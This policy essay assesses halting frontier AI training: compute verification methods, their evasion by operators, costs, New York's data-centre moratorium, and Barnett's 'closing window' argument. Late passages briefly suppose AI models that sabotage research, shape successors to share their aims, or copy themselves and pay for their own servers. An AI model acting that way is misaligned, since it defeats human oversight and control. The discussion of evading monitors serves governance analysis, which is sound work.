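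At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a working system would have to combine readings from many chips or use a less sensitive alarm. The test model was also tiny, with 168 million weights. A bigger problem is that inspectors would have to make the reference recordings on the operator's own machines. Kimpson found that some faults in the recordings make the monitor sound its alarm constantly, which inspectors would notice. Other faults make it miss hidden training while appearing to work normally.

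### Other ways of checking

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to establish that the declared work is what the operator says it is, that it follows the rules, and that the known data centres are doing no other work. They also have to look for hidden data centres, mostly by tracking chips. The methods below apply to known data centres.

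| Method | What it can detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Gaps and contradictions in a company's own account | Usable now, but weak without other checks |
| Inspectors and embedded auditors | Missing chips, unexplained jobs, altered equipment | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | A secret project known to several employees | Usable now; results depend on loyalty |
| Network measurements | The heavy data traffic of ordinary training | Needs prototypes and pilots |
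| Power measurements | The rhythm of training, or a departure from declared work | Tested on single chips and in simulation |
| Chip-based records | What each chip has run | Features exist, but probably not secure enough against a state |
| Re-running samples | False descriptions of declared work | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Switching chips off | Almost any large use at all | Usable now, at great cost |

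Assessments differ on how ready the verification methods are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical access to data centres could often substitute for the missing technology. Eight months later, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave their top rating to inspections, whistleblowers, mandatory reporting and data-centre-level controls, and their lowest to monitoring by software or special chip features.

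Baker and colleagues were more cautious about equipment installed in data centres, and expected a determined government to get around it until much more research had been done. This is compatible with a top rating from Barnett and colleagues, which means that no technical obstacle prevents anyone from installing a method, not that the method would survive an attack by a state. The 2026 tests have made power measurements look more promising than they did in 2024, but have not shown that they would survive such an attack.

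For a halt within the United States, auditors and company staff may be enough to detect hidden use of halted chips. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose such a halt today with little preparation, relying on auditors who have the same access to company systems as employees. If the penalties were harsh, protected interviews with staff might be enough on their own. Hiding the 5,000-chip run would mean falsifying the records of which jobs ran where, and several engineers would probably have to know. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide for inspections, but only to check that a company had obeyed a shutdown order.

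A foreign government is harder to check in this way because it can choose loyal staff, threaten those who talk, and prepare for visits. An international halt would therefore probably depend more on measurements than a domestic one would.

**Network traffic.** Training moves far more data between chips than inference does. A thousand-token answer is about 5 kilobytes of text, while one full set of changes to Llama 3.1's weights is 810 gigabytes. A rack of servers limited to sending 10 megabytes a second could still deliver about 2,000 such answers a second, but would need more than 22 hours to send the changes once. Scher and Thiergart considered this kind of limit especially promising because inspectors could impose it without seeing the operator's code. The limit suits text better than video, and training methods that exchange data less often would weaken it. It also does little to stop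 a rack from generating attempts for reinforcement learning, since these can be sent out as ordinary text.

Inspectors could instead record the traffic with a device called a network tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes watching the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would avoid putting a device on every chip. Taps inside a cluster would provide more detail, but Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved problems with splitting the optical signals and making enough secure equipment. Cankaya wants the next step to be a demonstration on an inference-only data centre.

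An operator could keep a record of every job and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of it, so that nobody could alter the record later unnoticed. Inspectors would then re-run randomly chosen jobs on a separate cluster and compare the results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines this with network taps, which give independent evidence of what data went in and out.

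A few random checks can cover a lot of recorded work. If a fraction *f* of the work is false, the chance that *n* checks all miss it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 5 percent false, 59 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. With 0.16 percent false, which corresponds to 160 chips in 100,000, the same chance requires about 1,900 checks. These figures assume that inspectors would recognise a false entry whenever they re-ran one.

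But sampling the record cannot reveal work that the operator left out of it. The inspectors therefore also need compute accounting, which compares the time the declared jobs required with the time available. Over 180 days, 100,000 chips provide 432 million chip-hours, and the hidden run would use 21.6 million of them. To notice that gap, inspectors must know quite accurately how long the declared jobs should take. The re-running cluster would also handle secret weights and customers' private conversations, so the operator would have to trust it not to leak them. The inspectors, in turn, would have to trust its results.

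A chip could keep a log of its own work. Current chips already measure their power use, temperature and activity, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used more than 1,400 records of such measurements to develop software that recognises training. Kimpson reports that software of this kind has reached 98 percent accuracy, but that its accuracy fell to 43 percent against one disguise that was new to it. The operator could also falsify the measurements, because it controls the machines that produce them.

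Better security features might prevent that. Baker and colleagues describe chips that run only approved system software and sign their logs with a secret key. Some chips have versions of these features, but existing ones may need replacing before a rival state would trust them. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues go further, proposing a "Compute Pause Button" built from chips that stop at a FLOP limit or need a renewable licence to keep working. They acknowledge that the hardware is not ready. The millions of chips already installed would lack the feature even if Nvidia began selling such chips tomorrow.

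### Switching everything off

A government that distrusts all of these methods can have the chips switched off. Barnett describes this as a last resort, with inspectors from rival states confirming that the machines have no power. A data centre then becomes almost as easy to check as an idle rig, because an ordinary power meter can detect that chips are running even though it cannot identify what they are doing. The 100,000-chip cluster's power draw would fall from about 140 megawatts to nearly nothing, so 5,000 chips training in secret would stand out by drawing about 7 megawatts.

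Switching off the chips would stop every permitted use, as if the 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium had shut producing wells too. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour each, 100,000 H100s would bring in about $860 million over 180 days. Switching them off would save perhaps $40 million in electricity. If inspectors let inference continue and used 2 percent of the chips' time to re-run samples, the owner would lose about $17 million in rent, plus the cost of staff and sensors, and customers would keep services that the halt was not meant to stop.

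As a compromise between the two, if half the cluster had been training before the halt, its owner could switch off that half and keep serving customers with the rest. Inspectors would then have a much simpler task in the switched-off half and half as many working chips to monitor.

Preparation largely determines whether a government could keep its AI chips running inference during a halt or would have to shut them down. The AI Futures Project expects that if the United States and China agreed to halt without having prepared, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. Data centres already modified to do only inference might avoid this. Scher and colleagues would keep inference going from the start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, with fewer inspections as better technology arrived.

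Neither choice removes the chips. If a halt collapsed, companies could turn them all back to training at once, and the AI Futures Project warns that progress could then be very fast. A long halt would increase this risk if it let companies keep buying chips for inference.

### How much leakage can a halt tolerate?

Supporters of a halt can fairly reply that people secretly break physical bans too. The Montreal Protocol ended permitted production of CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had been rising again since about 2012, and other scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The extra emissions fell after the authorities there acted. The ban still eliminated most of the world's production, even though some factories broke it for years before anyone noticed.

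The 1942 order that closed American gold mines exempted the smallest ones because they employed few of the miners the government wanted. The draft AI agreement similarly allows groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors can reasonably ignore them unless somebody connects many such groups.

Nuclear inspectors also work with a margin of error. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. So the agency supplements the plant's accounts with cameras, seals and inspectors. Baker and colleagues recommend combining methods for the same reason. If three independent checks each had an even chance of catching a hidden run, at least one would catch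 it seven times in eight.

The comparison with CFC-11 is limited because the gas does more damage as more of it is released, so a small leak does little harm. A hidden training run might do no harm until it produced a dangerous model, which anyone with the weights could then copy. A ban that stopped 95 percent of training would fail if the remaining 5 percent was enough to produce such a model. A halt can therefore tolerate small violations only if its limit is set well below the level at which training becomes dangerous, and nobody knows exactly what that level is.

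More time usually helps inspectors find a hidden run. If each day gave them an independent 2 percent chance, they would have a 97 percent chance of finding it within 180 days. But the chances may not be independent, because a disguise that works one day may well work the next. In the data-centre simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, nearly all the runs that escaped detection for a day would have kept escaping the same test, however long it continued. Using a different kind of check would therefore improve inspectors' chances more than repeating the same one for longer.

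A company also has less to gain from a small violation than these calculations imply. Someone who pumps oil illegally can sell it, but a company that trained a model during a halt could not release it without inviting questions about where it came from. The company could use the model internally or wait for the halt to end, but any employee who knew about it could become a witness. A government that wanted a model for its own military or intelligence agencies would not need to release it, so it would have much more reason to cheat and would be much harder to catch.

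## In what ways is AI easier to halt than a mine or a factory?

Frontier AI training is in some respects easier to stop than mining or manufacturing, although a halt is hard to enforce because training runs can be hidden and model weights are easy to move. Five companies do most of the frontier training in the United States, whereas a government that wanted to close all of the country's mines, of which there are about 13,000, would have to deal with thousands of owners.

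Halting AI training is also less likely to damage equipment. A deep mine floods if nobody runs the pumps, and iron that solidifies inside a blast furnace can ruin it. Engineers can stop a training run by saving a checkpoint and ending the job. Finished models can also be withdrawn quickly, as Anthropic did with two of them in one evening in June.

### Few companies, few sites, few suppliers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. It converts every type of chip into the equivalent number of H100s.

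| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a government could stop their training through the companies that own the chips as well as directly. Ownership is also concentrated in a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

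Much of this hardware sits in a few very large buildings. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, and the five largest account for 28 percent of that. The biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s and could in principle repeat the Llama 3.1 training run in 18 hours. Epoch finds and measures these sites using satellite images and building permits, so a government could find them too. Stationing inspectors at all 99 would be manageable, since that is less than twice the number of nuclear power plants in the United States.

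The list is far from complete. The 86 sites on it in September held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A government would need the owners' records for the rest.

The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Most of those factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Governments could use this bottleneck to refuse new chips to anyone who would not accept inspection, though this would not affect chips already sold. China is trying to build its own supply chain but is well behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of roughly 100,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

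Frontier AI also depends on a small number of researchers, and some of them would welcome restraint. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the July letter asking for the means to slow down, whereas nobody in Louisiana organised a petition of rig workers in favour of the drilling moratorium.

### What a training halt would cost

An AI company that stopped training could keep selling the models it already had, whereas a closed factory earns nothing. Those sales are large. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and had reportedly reached nearly $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

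The halted chips could also earn money. OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving customers. If half of its 1.74 million H100 equivalents were on research when a halt began, and all of them sat idle for 180 days, that would waste about $7.5 billion at $2 an hour each. But computing was so scarce in 2026 that rental prices rose by about 30 percent, so OpenAI could probably put many of those chips to work for customers without moving them, whereas in 2010 the nearest work for some of the idle drilling rigs was in Egypt or Brazil.

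A ban on large runs alone would idle even fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Such a ban would therefore cause little disruption, but it would also be weak, because those experiments produce better training methods.

A company normally loses customers when its models fall behind. If an American halt applied to every developer in the country, none would lose customers this way, at least until Chinese developers caught up.

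The bigger cost would fall on investments made in the expectation of better models. In early 2026, American spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking was running at more than $400 billion a year, or 1.4 percent of GDP. If a long halt cut that in half, the drop would be more than a hundred times the $1.8 billion drop in Gulf spending caused by the drilling moratorium. American output would fall by less than spending, because many of the chips are imported.

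Debt makes this worse. In June Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of the five big cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building. Their customers have large commitments too. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Those bills would continue during a halt. Lenders might tolerate a six-month pause, but an indefinite one would make them question the value of data centres designed for the next generation of models.

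Some of that loss may come even without a halt. Epoch AI estimated worldwide AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year and doubted that spending could keep growing at its recent rate unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

Companies with this much at stake will fight a halt. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Barnett also cites an AI company that apparently paid for an AI-generated news site attacking its critics. Concentration helps the companies here, because five can organise a campaign far more easily than thousands of mine owners can.

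### New York's moratorium on data centres

Training a model needs no permit, but the building that houses the chips usually does. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide data centre moratorium in the United States. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the state's environmental department must put on hold any application for a discretionary permit (one that officials are free to refuse) to build or expand a data centre that can use 50 megawatts or more. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It does not affect local permits or applications already complete on 14 July.

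The moratorium lasts until the state finishes a general study of how data centres affect the environment and the grid. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). In early November officials were still deciding what the study would cover. A coalition of 24 groups complained that the draft dealt mostly with grid connections and neglected air, water and energy bills (readMedia, *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!*, 2026).

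In June the legislature had passed a stricter bill, with a threshold of 20 megawatts and separate electricity and water rates for data centres. The bill had still not reached Hochul's desk on 2 December, when *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) covered a rally for it.

Hochul acted over utility bills, water and the grid, and the danger of advanced AI played no part in her order. By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, more than New York City's peak demand. Voters can see that kind of harm on their electricity bills, so the conditions for halting data centres are much closer to those that made the drilling halt possible.

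It also meets the same resistance. News From The States reports that Ed Nadeau, who leads the state's association of pipe trades unions, worried about construction jobs lost during the bill's 12-month freeze. Technology companies argued that such moratoriums help China. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that Maine's governor vetoed a similar measure because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had lost its mill.

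The moratorium does not stop any training. More than 130 data centres already operate in New York, and the order does not restrict what their chips compute. The largest AI sites are in other states. Even a new building in New York would be exempt if it stayed just under the threshold. At 49 megawatts, it could run about 35,000 H100s, which could train Llama 3.1 in a month.

A national freeze on construction would have a larger effect, but a slower one. The largest sites take up to two years to build, so projects already under way would keep adding capacity unless the freeze covered them too. Owners could also replace old chips with better ones. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025 while its computing power more than quadrupled, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

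In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on building data centres in the United States, although their group, ControlAI, wants superintelligent AI prohibited everywhere. They argue that companies would use the data centres they have, build new ones abroad and spend more on improving algorithms. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 cost perhaps $43,000 in 2019 and costs about $73 now, though cheaper hardware explains part of the fall.

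A construction ban cannot replace a training halt, but it could be useful alongside one because it would limit the build-up of chips that companies could use for training once the halt ended.

### Slowing AI from inside the companies

There are so few developers that a government could put auditors inside every one. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for pacing depend on this. The group describes four options, starting with the simplest, and would use either the second or the third, but not both.

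| Option | Rule | How the government would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No improvement in frontier models, including unreleased ones | Auditors check, for example, that companies use chips only to serve outside customers |
| Compute shares | At least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors check the shares, and capability tests show whether progress has slowed |
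| Older models only | Companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors review what the models are doing and decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | For example, less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month | Independent assessors with an employee's access estimate the risk |

The 25 percent share for safety research is hard to enforce because auditors can't easily tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay for all of the work and give its competitors the benefit. The group would start the share at about 5 percent and raise it if the rule worked.

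This option would slow frontier training considerably without ending it. For OpenAI in December 2025, the remaining 5 percent of compute would have been about 87,000 H100 equivalents, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 33 days.

The nine-month rule would slow progress most if AI is greatly speeding up AI research. People who doubt that this is happening should therefore expect little slowdown, which gives the rule a political advantage. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims.

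The group considers the risk limit the best option in principle and the hardest to carry out. It admits that a limit of 1 percent a month is enormously high by the standards of aviation, where the FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Because the estimates would depend on judgement, companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use a harsh estimate to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are harder to abuse because anyone with the records can check the arithmetic.

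The AI Futures Project may be right that the government could in practice start today, but a reader commenting on its post objected that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or caps on capability. The group concedes that some of its proposals may need Congress. In the meantime, it suggests pilots, beginning with a safety share of 5 to 20 percent.

A plan from the Institute for Progress (IFP) would take effect only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold set in advance. Companies would then have incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or making automated AI research safer. People who worry about the danger and people who doubt it could both accept this more easily than an immediate halt, provided they could agree on the threshold.

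### Barnett's closing window

Barnett argues that AI is losing the features that make it easy to restrain. He lists 15 developments, in four groups, that could leave governments unable to restrain it, and rates how hard each development would be to reverse.

| Group | Developments | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Untracked chips; a wider spread of chipmakers | Difficult |
| | Operators defeating the monitoring of chips | Yes |
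| Weaker compute limits | Distributed training; failed limits on research | Difficult |
| | Better training methods; new kinds of AI | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without people | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Dependence on AI; a more divided world | Difficult |
| | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Yes |

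Only five of the 15 are almost impossible to reverse, and all five involve knowledge or software.

The dangerous models are the most serious group. Barnett includes models that could do most AI research themselves, even if they were otherwise harmless, because they could produce a dangerous successor. Even tamper-proof logs could not prove to a rival government that every copy of such a model was gone, since someone might have reconstructed the weights from the physical signals from chips. A model that could copy itself and pay for its own servers would be worse. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers using electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet to stop such a model, but doubts that even those would be enough.

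He sees no reliable warning before a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. Tests are also poor at showing whether a model could speed up AI research enough to be dangerous. A government might find out only afterwards that it had waited too long.

The problem with this argument is that it applies equally well at any date, because it never counts a lack of warning signs as reassurance. Barnett answers that acting early can be cheap. He wants governments to locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and steer small buyers towards renting chips instead of owning them. He would also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, make developers report on their models' capabilities, and start talks with China. These measures would not stop any training. His argument is persuasive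 for such cheap measures, but much weaker as a case for an immediate halt that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Will computing stay concentrated?

The trend in hardware ownership seems to contradict Barnett. The five largest owners hold a rising share, and the record for computing power at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are also growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. If theirs quadrupled each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Frontier training is also becoming so expensive that few newcomers can afford it.

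But Barnett worries about the number of chips outside the big data centres, which can rise even as their share of the total falls. The world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Owners outside the five largest held 29 percent of them, or 5.8 million. Even if their share was still 37 percent at the start of 2025, as it had been in early 2024, their holdings more than doubled that year. If the world total tripled twice more while their share halved, they would hold about 26 million.

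Most of these chips are not hidden. Some are in SpaceX's Colossus sites, and many others belong to well-known cloud companies. But 10,000 H100s, less than 0.2 percent of 5.8 million, could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 290 days. High concentration therefore makes it easy to halt the leading companies, but it is weak evidence about whether a determined government or smuggler could assemble one large cluster.

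Concentration also does not prevent the developments that Barnett considers hardest to reverse. The companies with the most chips are the most likely to train a model that can automate AI research, and they are trying to. An order to five companies could prevent that, but only if it came before one of them succeeded.
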